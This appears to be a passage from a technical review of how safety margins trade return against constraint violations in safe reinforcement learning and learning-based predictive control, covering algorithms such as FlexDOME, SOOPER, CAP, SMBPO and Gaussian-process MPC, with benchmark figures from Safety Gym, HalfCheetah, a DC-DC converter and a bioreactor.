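*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules out this kind of offsetting. It limits the average cost at each step, so low cost at one step cannot make up for high cost at another, and it counts only the amounts over the limit toward the total violation. The agent may still violate the constraint while exploring, but the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

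Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider an agent that has to estimate the safety limit because it doesn't know it. Regret and violation both grow as √T over T episodes, with violation measured so that safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. A pessimistic estimate of the limit reduces violations but can raise regret, because it acts as another safety margin.

### FlexDOME's shrinking margin

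FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, aims to bound violations without cancellation and without a known safe policy. In each episode t it takes these steps:

1. It updates its estimates of the rewards, the constraint, the limit and the transitions.
2. It scores the current policy's actions by their estimated reward, plus the multiplier times their contribution to safety, plus a bonus for randomness.
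3. It makes high-scoring actions somewhat more likely, using a step size of t^(−5/6).
4. It raises the multiplier if the policy falls short of the limit plus the margin, and otherwise lowers it. An additional penalty pulls the multiplier towards zero.
5. It runs the new policy for an episode and records the results.

The randomness bonus and the penalty on the multiplier both shrink as t^(−1/6). They are meant to stop the policy from swinging between too risky and too cautious, as tends to happen with multiplier methods. A large enough swing would exceed any modest margin. The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

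The rate of the margin follows from the way violations add up. In each episode, the violation is at most

max(0, errorₜ − marginₜ).

The error has four parts. The effect of the starting policy fades as t^(−1/2), and the error from taking discrete learning steps fades as t^(−1/3). The estimation error and the distortion from the bonus and penalty fade only as t^(−1/6), so they determine how slowly the margin must shrink.

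Suppose the error is exactly t^(−1/6) and a designer picks a margin of 2t^(−1/3). The margin covers the error for the first 64 episodes. By episode 1,000,000, the error is 0.1 and the margin is 0.02, which leaves a possible violation of 0.08 in that episode and similar amounts in nearby ones. Over T episodes, the total possible violation grows without bound, on the order of T^(5/6). Without cancellation, the margin has to cover the error in nearly every episode, so it must start large enough and shrink no faster than the error.

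A safety margin that shrinks slowly lowers the return for a long time. FlexDOME's total violation is nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically, but its regret bound grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes. After a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000. Halving the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes at the T^(5/6) rate, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

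| Algorithm | What the designer must know | Violation during learning | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy | None | √K |
| DOPE and DOPE+ | A safe policy | None | √K, with smaller constants |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | A cost below the limit that some policy achieves | Bounded, with cancellation | √K |
| FlexDOME | The size of the Slater gap | Nearly constant, without cancellation | K^(5/6) |

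The comparison suggests that knowing one safe policy helps a great deal, since OptPess-LP has lower regret and fewer violations. The comparison is not quite fair, because FlexDOME also guarantees that its latest policy approaches the best one, while many rival guarantees cover only an average over all the policies used. Zuo and colleagues describe T^(5/6) as the best balance their framework allows, but they do not prove that every algorithm must have regret that high.

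### Theory and practice

In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 10^(−5) because it was too conservative. They also multiplied the exploration bonus by 10^(−3). They used randomly generated tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, in which every action earned either reward or safety credit but never both.

Working out the formula makes the size of the reduction less surprising. With these dimensions and the most favourable possible Slater gap, 2.5, the theoretical margin is about 4,900 after 80,000 episodes. The total safety score in an episode cannot exceed 5, so no policy could come close to meeting the constraint. The scaled margin after the same number of episodes is about 0.05, or 2% of the gap.

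With the scaled margin, FlexDOME was the only one of three algorithms to keep violations near zero over the 80,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, when the limit varied randomly between episodes. It was also the safest with a fixed limit, but had slightly higher regret than UOpt-RPGPD, a recent competitor. Larger margins reduced violations further but raised regret.

But the guarantee does not cover these runs, because the proof requires the margin to exceed the errors and the scaled margin does not. At episode 80,000, the proof allows for a distortion of up to 1.2 from the bonus and penalty alone, while the margin is 0.05. The distortion and the margin shrink at nearly the same rate, so running more episodes does not help in practice. With so small a margin, the same argument gives a bound on violation that grows as T^(5/6) rather than a near-constant one.

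Restoring the full margin would not make the guarantee useful at this scale either. The proof assumes the largest possible violation in every episode until the margin falls below half the Slater gap, which would take far more than 80,000 episodes. The constant in the near-constant bound is therefore far larger than any total violation the experiment could have produced.

The low violations are thus an experimental result that depends on tuning the margin with access to the true violations and regret at each setting, which is easy in a simulator with 20 states. A designer who has to choose the margin before the first real episode can use the theory to decide how fast it should shrink, but not how wide it should be.

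## Measured trade-offs in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Theory gives little guidance on how wide a margin should be, so designers depend on experiments that try several widths and record both return and constraint violations. Few studies do this, and most of them vary the margin in only one or two simulated tasks.

### The tasks

Many of these experiments use Safety Gym or copies of its tasks. A simulated robot moves around a flat arena whose layout changes from episode to episode. The robot can be a simple "point" that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "doggo". In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, then gets a new one. Its reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to the target, plus 1 on arrival. Hazards are marked areas that the robot can drive through, but doing so counts as a safety violation. Vases are light objects that it can knock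 around, and pillars are fixed obstacles. A margin can reduce return in the Goal task because the shortest route to a target may cross a hazard. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor released in 2023, keeps these tasks and adds others, including some in which robots run under a speed limit.

### SOOPER's pessimism weight

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduce SOOPER, an algorithm that explores with a cautious policy as a fallback. The designer supplies the cautious policy, for example by training it in a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER adds up three quantities, leaving out discounting:

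cost so far + predicted remaining cost + w × model uncertainty.

The predicted remaining cost is the cost expected if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. The total is the cost so far, plus this prediction, plus the uncertainty multiplied by the pessimism weight w. If the total is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses the action. A larger w therefore gives a wider safety margin. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, the predicted remaining cost is 8 and the uncertainty is 5. With w = 1 the total is 23 and the agent takes the action, but with w = 2 it is 28 and the cautious policy chooses instead.

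Wendl and colleagues varied the weight w on CartpoleSwingup, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. Raising w made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently and reduced its return only slightly. Their experiments use five random seeds (independent training runs) by default. They present the results as learning curves, which show the direction of the trade-off more clearly than its size.

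One likely reason for the small loss is that the margin shrinks as the model improves, because the model's uncertainty falls and the same w adds less to the predicted cost. In a related test on CartpoleSwingup and a simulated race car, SOOPER used the cautious policy less often as training progressed. Wendl and colleagues also started SOOPER from three cautious policies that differed in conservatism, on a Goal task with many obstacles. Their initial returns differed, but all three runs reached near-optimal performance within the limit. In that task, extra caution at the start delayed high returns but did not permanently reduce them.

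The fallback's performance also matters. In another Goal task, Wendl and colleagues halved the target's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SOOPER fell back on a policy that could already drive to the larger target. Another algorithm, SAILR, started from the same policy but braked whenever it predicted danger. Both stayed within the limit, but SAILR learned more slowly. The algorithms differ in other ways, so braking may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the mixing bound, under which the loss from a margin is smaller when the safe alternative also earns a good return.

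### Margins that shrink with more data

Lim and Yoo (2026) provide the most detailed figures in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. They train CPO on thousands of simulated robots at once, and each robot takes only 10 steps between policy updates. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so no robot completes one within a single batch. Lim and Yoo start the robots at different points so that together they cover all 1,000 steps, then combine the costs to estimate the cost of a full episode.

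This estimate is noisy, so the algorithm requires

estimated cost + β + ε ≤ 25.

The term β covers sampling error. The term ε covers a subtler problem, which is that the robots' current positions partly reflect what earlier policies did. With E robots, β is

√(2S² ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)),

where S is the standard deviation of the individual robots' estimates, R is the largest value that one of them could take, and δ is the accepted chance of underestimating by more than β, here 5%.

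Each robot's 10 steps represent 1,000, so its estimate can be as high as 1,000. The part of β that depends on R is about 4.3 with 2,000 robots and 0.3 with 32,000. If S stays the same, the part that depends on S falls to a quarter of its value with the larger number of robots.

Lim and Yoo ran the point robot on the Goal task with and without this margin, using eight seeds for each setting. The arena had eight hazards and a vase, but only hazards incurred a cost. The figures are averages over the last 10 of 500 training updates:

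| Robots in parallel | Return without margin | Cost without margin | Return with margin | Cost with margin | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.57 | 27.08 | 7.56 | 13.88 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 17.28 | 26.27 | 13.42 | 20.00 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 21.23 | 27.02 | 18.83 | 21.19 | 11% |
| 16,000 | 23.07 | 25.73 | 22.30 | 22.66 | 3% |
| 32,000 | 23.81 | 25.07 | 23.43 | 23.06 | 2% |

With 2,000 robots, the margin halved the return and kept the agent 11 units below the limit, though it was allowed to reach it. With 32,000, the margin reduced the return by only 0.38, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds (about 0.7) and could be noise. All five agents without a margin slightly exceeded the limit, so the last column somewhat overstates how much the margin reduces return.

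The car robot lost less return than the point robot, although its cost fell by about as much. With 2,000 robots, its return fell from 25.12 to 18.52, a loss of 26%.

The table changes two things at once, because more robots mean both a narrower margin and more training data. Another of Lim and Yoo's experiments helps to separate them. They collected 80,000 steps per update either from 8,000 robots taking 10 steps each or from 2,000 robots taking 40 steps each. The amount of data is the same, but the margin is wider with 2,000 robots because there are fewer independent estimates to average. For the car, the results were:

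| Setting | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No margin, 8,000 robots | 32.17 | 26.52 |
| No margin, 2,000 robots | 32.55 | 26.54 |
| Margin, 8,000 robots | 29.57 | 21.06 |
| Margin, 2,000 robots | 26.76 | 16.69 |

Without a margin, the two ways of collecting data gave almost the same result, so most of the difference between the last two rows probably comes from the margin. Reducing the cost from 26.5 to 21.1 lost about 0.48 of return per unit of cost, and reducing it further to 16.7 lost about 0.64. The point robot shows the same pattern, losing 0.41 per unit and then 0.50. A concave frontier would produce this pattern, but results vary too much between seeds for either robot's figures alone to establish that the frontier is concave.

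Lim and Yoo also tested β and ε separately. With 8,000 point robots, ε alone left the cost unchanged at 27.02, while β alone reduced it to 22.69. Nearly all of the safety gain therefore came from β, which allows for sampling error. They say judging how useful ε is would take further tests on tasks where earlier policies have more influence on the robots' positions.

A margin covers only the errors that its formula includes. In one variant, Lim and Yoo estimated cost with a critic, a neural network trained to predict future cost from the current state. β does not cover the critic's own errors. With 8,000 point robots, the margin reduced the average cost from 27.82 to 26.91, still above the limit, and reduced the return from 21.46 to 20.55.

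Improving the cost estimate can do more than widening the safety margin. When Lim and Yoo started all 2,000 point robots at the same moment, the algorithm had to reuse old cost figures between completed episodes. The average cost was 55.48 and the return was 15.13. Staggering the starts cut the cost by about half, to 27.08, without any margin. The return fell slightly, to 14.57, but returns varied so widely between seeds that this drop means little.

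### Limits below zero

He et al. tested a range of cost limits in Safety Gym. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both settled at an average cost of about 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but neither eliminated constraint violations when the limit was zero.

Negative limits helped only CPO, which came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but lost much of its return.

In the hazard tasks, the cost is how far the robot has gone inside a hazard, and in the pillar tasks it is 1 for each step in contact with a pillar. Neither cost can be negative, so limits of −0.1 and −1.0 are both impossible to meet, and any difference in their effects comes from how CPO works. The −0.1 limit probably has a milder effect because CPO relies on an approximation that can predict a cost slightly below zero. At that limit, CPO may sometimes find a policy that appears to meet it, and can then resume improving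 return instead of only reducing cost.

He et al. explain PPO-Lagrangian's result by noting that a negative cost limit leads to much the same penalty as a limit of zero. At zero, the multiplier already rises whenever there is any cost, so lowering the limit further adds little.

### Costs for getting close

He and colleagues also left the limit at zero and changed what counts as a cost. Their dense cost for each step was

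max(previous distance to the nearest hazard − current distance, 0).

The robot incurs a penalty for every step towards a hazard, even a distant one. This margin is very wide because even a safe route to the target usually approaches some hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but had a poor return, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory return. A designer who had tested this margin only with CPO might have rejected it for PPO-Lagrangian too.

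Small changes to the formula had large effects. Assigning a cost of 1 to any step closer, however short, brought CPO to zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian close to it, but both lost most of their return. When costs could be negative, so that moving away reduced the total, both algorithms had violations. For a fixed hazard, the costs of steps towards it and away from it add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot can therefore drive straight through the hazard and still have a total cost below zero if it ends up further away than it began.

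A more conventional margin extends the hazard's boundary. He and colleagues tried several widths with PPO-Lagrangian. The widest they describe, a "3x" margin, eliminated violations but produced much less return than their method, AutoCost, which automatically searches for an additional cost function. AutoCost starts with 50 small neural networks, trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each, keeps the best tenth and randomly changes them to produce the next generation. The network it selected adds cost only near hazards.

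In tests with five seeds, the winning network eliminated violations for both algorithms on the point and car robots, with some loss of return. On the doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian learned to move usefully while avoiding violations. The comparison with the 3x margin shows that two margins can prevent violations equally well but differ greatly in how much they reduce return.

### Penalty weights from 0 to 10

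Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a pessimistic cost estimate. Their agent, CAP, plans with a learned model and adds κ times the model's uncertainty to each step's predicted cost. They compared fixed values of κ with an adaptive version, which updates it after every episode:

new κ = old κ + learning rate × (episode's cost − limit).

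The weight rises after an episode over the limit and falls after an episode below it, but never goes below zero.

One of the tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs forwards. The cost was the robot's speed, and the limit of 152 was half the speed of an expert trained without a constraint. Over 100 training episodes, the results were:

| Weight κ | Final return | Final cost | Training episodes over the limit |
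|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

Raising κ from 0.1 to 1 takes the agent from 18% above the limit to 27% below it. At κ = 10 it barely moves, because the penalty keeps it from exploring enough to learn to run. The adaptive version ends 5% below the limit and earns a third more return than the agent with κ = 1.

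Ma and colleagues built the trade-off into the HalfCheetah task, since the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. In every setting where the agent learned to run, it earned between 8 and 10 units of return per unit of cost. HalfCheetah is therefore a good test of whether an algorithm can stop near a limit, but it provides little evidence of how much return an agent would lose to a margin in tasks where it can find a safer route.

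Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increased the return and lowered the cost. This could not happen if both agents were on the frontier, because a tighter cost limit can never raise the best return. The agent without a penalty may have been exploiting errors in its model, which a small penalty discourages. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

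The second task, Car-Racing, gives the agent an overhead image of a track and a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skids. The cost limit was zero. After 200 episodes, the agents with κ = 1, κ = 10 and the adaptive weight all had a final cost of 0.4, but their returns were 6.2, 1.0 and 21.7, respectively. The two fixed weights were over-conservative by this measure, because their agents earned less than a third of the adaptive agent's return with no reduction in final cost.

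The ranking changes if violations during training count as well. The adaptive agent skidded in 93.3 training episodes on average, compared with 30.3 for the agent with a fixed weight of κ = 1. A designer whose car trains on a real track might prefer that fixed weight, despite its much lower return. Increasing the weight to 10 raised the number of episodes with skids to 52.

Ma and colleagues used a simpler setting, a grid of 64 squares with random rewards and costs, but had better statistics. They tested 100 random grids and updated the policy 30 times on each. Without a penalty, about 10 of the 30 policies broke the limit, and the final return was 0.50. With a fixed penalty weight of κ = 0.1, fewer than one did on average, and the return was 0.454, a loss of 9%. With an adaptive κ, none did, and the return was 0.494. The fixed weight was too strict on some grids and too loose on others,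 so a weight that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular task.

### A charge for catastrophic states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a penalty for tasks where a single violation, such as a walking robot falling over, ends the episode. Its algorithm, SMBPO, treats an unsafe state as one the robot can never leave, with a reward of −C at every step from then on. This "terminal cost" C must be large enough that no reward collected beforehand makes the fall worthwhile.

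For a deterministic environment, they prove that the best policy always acts safely if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest number of steps between the point where a fall becomes unavoidable and the fall itself. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalty C must exceed 0.11 when H is 10 and 1.73 when H is 100. The required penalty grows with H because the robot can collect more reward before the fall and discounting makes a later penalty count for less.

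Thomas and colleagues also set C by hand to several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning of reward. At least part of the loss is a delay, because an agent that learns slowly has a lower return at any given point in training, even if it would eventually catch up. A comparison that stops early will therefore show a larger loss from the margin than one that runs longer.

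SMBPO's safety proof relies on the worst outcome possible under its model. In practice, Thomas and colleagues used the average over several models, because the worst case was probably too conservative and harmed exploration. In their main experiments, with five seeds on four simulated robots, this less cautious version matched or exceeded the returns of several other safe algorithms and had far fewer violations.

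### Frontiers in recorded data

Training a new agent at every limit is expensive. The Constrained Decision Transformer paper by Liu and colleagues offers a cheaper way to see the trade-off, using episodes that other agents have already recorded. Each episode becomes a point on a plot of return against cost. The upper edge of the cloud gives an estimate of the frontier:

frontier at limit b = highest return among recorded episodes with cost ≤ b.

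Liu and colleagues plot two example datasets. In one, the highest returns come from episodes above the limit, so an agent that respects the limit has to give up some return. In the other, the best episodes are already within the limit, so the agent gives up almost no return.

Both datasets come from the same environment, so the difference between their plots may come from which policies were recorded. The second dataset may show little return lost to a safety margin only because nobody recorded a fast, risky policy, in which case the plot underestimates the loss. Lucky episodes can also make a safe policy's return look higher than its average.

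The Constrained Decision Transformer could make sweeps over cost targets easier. This neural network predicts the next action from the recent history, a target return and a target cost. A designer can set the target cost to 10, then 20, then 40, without retraining. All the points then come from one trained network, so differences between training runs don't affect the comparison.

### Ratios of cost removed to return lost

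Some tasks have no stated limit, so there is no margin to measure. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies an agent that receives rewards and recordings of safe expert behaviour but no cost signal. The agent has to guess which states are unsafe by how much they differ from those the experts visited.

Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that judging whole episodes makes agents too cautious. One existing method scores an episode by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. If every step has a probability of 0.99, a 1,000-step episode scores about 0.00004, so the method rates almost any long episode as unsafe. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores individual steps instead. The agent earns the task's reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones, so it still has an incentive to return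 to safety after straying.

One way to compare agents without a common limit is to divide the percentage of cost removed by the percentage of return lost. A higher ratio suggests a cheaper gain in safety. The results above give these values, each relative to an agent without a margin or penalty:

| Comparison | Cost removed | Return lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 2,000 in parallel | 48.7% | 48.1% | 1.0 |
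| Point robot, 8,000 in parallel | 21.6% | 11.3% | 1.9 |
| Point robot, 32,000 in parallel | 8.0% | 1.6% | 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah, κ from 0 to 10 | 97.3% | 102.3% | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah, κ from 0 to 0.1 | 9.2% | −11.7% (a gain) | −0.8 |

A ratio of 1 is a warning sign because a designer can get it by parking the robot in some episodes. If a parked robot has no cost and no return, parking it in half of all episodes halves both. For the 2,000 point robots, parking in 49% of episodes would have reduced the cost to 13.88 and the return to 7.47. With the margin, the cost was the same and the return was 7.56, only 0.09 higher.

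High ratios are less reliable. With 32,000 robots, the return fell by 0.38. If it had fallen by 0.10, well within the variation between seeds, the ratio would have been 19 instead of 5. The HalfCheetah agent with κ = 0.1 improved on both cost and return, but it has the worst ratio in the table because its return went up. Its cost was also still over the limit of 152. The ratio doesn't reflect this, because a unit of cost counts the same whether removing it ends a violation or just widens an unnecessary margin.

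### One limit per benchmark

Most benchmark comparisons train every algorithm at a single cost limit and report the final return and cost. But algorithms given the same limit settle at different distances from it. This distance is the effective margin, and it affects the return just as a deliberate margin would.

The comparison that Ma and colleagues make between CAP and other algorithms on HalfCheetah is a good example. FOCOPS is a constrained method that, like CPO, limits how much each update can change the policy. CAP trained for 100,000 steps and the other two for a million. All three had a limit of 152:

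| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Return per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 1,591.4 | 160.2 | 9.9 |
| CAP, adaptive weight | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 10.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,436.8 | 150.7 | 9.5 |

FOCOPS has the highest return but exceeds the limit, while CAP stays below it. Since return rises roughly in proportion to speed in this task, scaling each agent to a cost of exactly 152 gives a rough correction. The returns would then be about 1,534 for CAP, 1,510 for FOCOPS and 1,449 for PPO-Lagrangian. This reverses the order of the top two, so much of FOCOPS's apparent advantage comes from running faster than the limit allows. In most tasks the frontier is not a straight line, so results at one limit are not enough to make this correction.

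Errors in the cost estimate can also create an unintended safety margin. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent learning from recorded data can overestimate every policy's return by the same amount without harm, because the ranking of policies stays the same. But the agent compares cost with a fixed limit, so overestimating every policy's cost by 5 has the same effect as lowering the limit by 5. In a benchmark, the lost return would look like a weakness of the algorithm, although a better cost estimate might remove it.

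Studies also count violations differently, which makes their results even harder to combine. Lim and Yoo average the cost at the end of training, Ma and colleagues also count the training episodes over the limit, and Thomas and colleagues count every violation during training. In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues report the largest average cost at any point in training. An algorithm that explores dangerously at first but behaves safely by the end of training would do well on the first measure and badly on the other three.

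To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its safety margin, experimenters would need to train each algorithm at several cost limits, plot its return against the cost it actually incurred, and compare the curves at equal cost. With five to eight seeds per point, as in the experiments above, this comparison could detect large differences such as the 48% loss with 2,000 robots, but detecting a 2% loss would take many more runs.

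## Measured trade-offs in learning-based control

A predictive controller with a learned model can calculate its own safety margin if the model also estimates how wrong its predictions might be. The width of the margin depends on how good the model is and on what the designer assumes about the noise. Experiments with a power converter, a bioreactor and miniature race cars suggest that improving either the model or the noise assumptions can raise performance without causing more violations. In this section, a violation is a state outside the permitted set, such as a car beyond the edge of its track.

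### From model error to margin

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, start with a simple physical model and use Gaussian process regression to learn its errors from recorded data. The regression gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near past data and larger elsewhere.

The controller first works out how uncertainty builds up along its plan. For a single quantity such as position, and leaving out correlations between errors, the rule is

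variance at the next step = a² × variance now + variance of the model's error + variance of the noise.

Here a is the fraction of any current deviation that carries over to the next step. The controller then moves the constraint inwards:

planned position ≤ limit − k × standard deviation,

where k depends on how often the designer allows violations.

Suppose a robot drives along a line 1 metre from a wall, and each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If nothing corrects these errors, the standard deviation after 30 steps is 0.55 metres. To limit the probability of hitting the wall to 1%, the robot would need a margin of about 1.3 metres, which is more than it has. But a real controller corrects its course along the way. If each correction halves the deviation, the standard deviation never exceeds 0.12 metres, and a margin of 0.27 metres is enough. Hewing and colleagues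 point out that a plan can therefore make control needlessly conservative if it ignores future corrections.

In one simulation, an underwater vehicle had to change its pitch angle without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. The learning controller started with no data on how drag varies with the vehicle's motion, so its first plan kept a safety margin towards the end, where its predictions were least certain. It then learned from new measurements as the vehicle moved. A standard controller with a linear model and no margin broke the pitch limit during both climbs, while the learning controller kept to it better.

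The calculated variance can itself be wrong. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues review the common approximations in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025). One replaces the curved model with a straight line around each planned state, which can make the calculated uncertainty too large or too small. Many methods also treat the model's errors at different steps as independent, but a model that underestimates friction at one step will probably do so at the next. In the robot example without corrections, 30 independent errors produce a standard deviation of 0.55 metres. If the same error repeats 30 times, the standard deviation is 3 metres, so a margin based on independence would be far too narrow.

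Other methods enclose every plausible error in a region and track how that region grows. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, this is more rigorous but tends to be overly conservative, because each step adds another overestimate.

### How many standard deviations

The multiple k depends on the shape of the error distribution, which designers often don't know. If the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a 1% violation probability requires 2.33 standard deviations. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives a multiple that works for every distribution:

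k = √((1 − δ)/δ),

where δ is the permitted violation probability. For 1%, this is √99, or 9.95.

The table also includes uniform errors, which are equally likely to take any value in a fixed range:

| Permitted violation probability | Normal errors | Uniform errors | Chebyshev, any errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.56 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.70 | 9.95 |

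The Chebyshev margin is so wide because it covers a worst case that few machines produce. For a 1% limit, that case is an error of 9.95 standard deviations one time in 100 and a tiny error in the opposite direction the other 99 times. If the errors are uniformly distributed instead, the margin for this limit is almost six times as wide as necessary.

A safety margin that assumes normally distributed errors can be too small or too large. If the errors are actually uniform, a margin meant to allow 10% violations allows 13%. But for a 1% limit, the normal margin is 2.33 standard deviations, while a uniform error can never exceed 1.73. The system would then never violate the constraint, and it would lose performance by ruling out violations that the specification allowed.

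Multiple constraints widen the margin further. A common approach divides the permitted probability of violation between them, so a robot with four walls and a total limit of 1% gets 0.25% per wall. With normal errors, this raises the margin k from 2.33 to 2.81 standard deviations. The approach is safe but can be too cautious, especially when several constraints rule out nearly the same states, because it counts the same violation more than once. Hewing and colleagues suggest that limiting the probability of violating each constraint separately can work better in practice.

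### Learning the margin from violations

A designer can avoid assuming an error distribution by trying different margins and counting the violations. Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023) do this in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* with a simulated DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage to another. Their model has two state variables, and the constraint requires the first to stay at or below zero for a chosen share of time steps.

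Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It runs the controller with a fixed margin for 500 time steps, so that the effects of the previous margin fade.
2. It runs for another 5,000 steps and records whether each one satisfies the constraint.
3. It uses all the records so far to estimate how the probability of satisfaction depends on the margin.
4. It switches to the smallest margin that appears to meet the target.

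If no margin appears to meet the target, the algorithm picks one at random. It also does this at every hundredth update to keep exploring. It can choose a negative margin, which loosens the constraint, in case the controller is already more conservative than necessary.

With a 90% target and uniform noise, the algorithm started with no margin and violated the constraint too often. After a few random attempts, it found a margin that was safe but too wide, then gradually narrowed it. After about 100 updates, the share of steps that satisfied the constraint was within one percentage point of the target. In one later run of 10,000 steps, it was 89.1%.

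Capone and colleagues then compared their algorithm with three other ways of setting the margin, at targets of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. They used uniform noise between −0.14 and 0.14, and then normal noise with almost the same standard deviation, about 0.08. Their algorithm came within 0.01 of every target and had a lower average control penalty than the other methods. The control penalty adds up squared deviations from the desired state and the effort of correcting them.

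The two methods that relied on Chebyshev inequalities did particularly badly with uniform noise. With normal noise, one of them performed about as well as the learned margin, because it could use the exact multiple of the standard deviation for a normal distribution instead of one that covers every possible distribution. This supports the view that unnecessarily wide margins caused much of the lost performance.

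The converter is a demanding test because the desired value of the constrained variable is zero, exactly at the limit, so any positive margin keeps the converter away from that value. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from the desired value, so doubling the margin roughly quadruples the added penalty. In a simplified case where the state stays at the tightened limit on average, a Chebyshev margin for 1% violations would add about 34 times the penalty of an exact margin for uniform noise. The loss would be smaller in a system whose best operating point is further inside the limit.

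Missing the target by 0.01 also matters more when the target is strict. A 60% target already allows violations in 40% of steps, so violations in another 1% of steps make little difference. With a 99% target, the same error could double the number of violations.

Learning the margin also requires violating constraints during training. Capone and colleagues allowed margins from −1 to 0.2, so five out of six random choices would loosen a constraint that the controller was already breaking too often. They suggest starting with only cautious margins and gradually allowing narrower ones. The 150 updates in the comparison took about 825,000 time steps, which is practical for a fast circuit but not for a chemical plant whose controller acts once every 20 hours.

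### A bioreactor with little data

For slow processes, a designer can run the trials in simulation instead. In *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes*, Bradford, Imsland and colleagues (2019) control a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment used in food and cosmetics. A batch lasts 240 hours, and every 20 hours the controller sets the light level and the flow of nitrate, a nutrient. Its objective is to maximise the final amount of pigment, with a small penalty for changing the settings.

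The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 mg/L throughout and finish below 150 mg/L. The ratio of pigment to biomass also has a limit. At most 10% of batches may break any of these limits at any point, which is stricter than allowing 10% of time steps to do so.

Chemical engineers often call a safety margin a "back-off". To set the back-offs, Bradford and colleagues draw 1,000 possible versions of the plant from the learned model and simulate a full batch on each. They adjust the back-offs until they are 99% confident that at least 90% of such batches would stay within the limits. Each version of the plant keeps the same errors throughout the batch, so they don't have to assume that errors at different steps are independent.

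The tests used a mathematical model instead of the real plant. Several controllers exceeded the 800 mg/L nitrate limit by up to 50 mg/L without back-offs, but stayed within the limits when back-offs were added.

The width of the back-offs depended heavily on the data:

| Model | Average nitrate back-off (mg/L) | Simulated batches within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 data points | 205.8 | 100% |
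| 60 data points | 34.2 | 91% |
| 100 data points | 38.8 | 93% |
| 50 data points, updated during the batch | 54.0 | 93% |

The amount of pigment lost to the back-offs is harder to determine, because Bradford and colleagues compare objective values only between controllers that use back-offs. The closest evidence comes from the controller with 50 data points and no updates. Its back-off was six times that of the controller with 60 points, and its objective value was on average over 30% lower than in the other cases. It reduced the nitrate flow early to ensure that it met the final limit, leaving the bacteria with less nutrient.

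The wide back-off was one cause, but the model also made poor predictions, so the controller would probably have chosen worse settings even without a margin.

Part of the back-off was also unnecessary by the method's own standard, since all 1,000 simulated batches stayed within the limits without it. The search is designed for cases where a back-off of zero fails. When zero works, Bradford and colleagues' listed steps keep widening the back-offs towards the maximum. Checking whether zero worked would have prevented the error.

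Removing the back-off would not have been safe either. Without it, the controller with 50 data points broke the nitrate limit on the stand-in for the real plant. The model had too little data in important regions, and its own simulations did not show the risk.

Updating the model during the batch reduced the nitrate back-off from 205.8 to 54.0 mg/L and gave a better average objective than using 60 data points without updates. Increasing the data from 60 to 100 points, still without updates, also raised the objective, even though the nitrate back-off widened slightly. Some of that gain probably came from better predictions and a narrower back-off on the pigment ratio.

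A narrower margin can come with a lower return. In another test, Bradford and colleagues penalised the controller for entering states where the model was uncertain. This reduced the average nitrate back-off from 36.2 to 23.3 mg/L, but the objective value fell slightly. The controller needed less margin because it stayed close to familiar conditions, but this ruled out some better ways of running the batch.

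### Race cars in simulation

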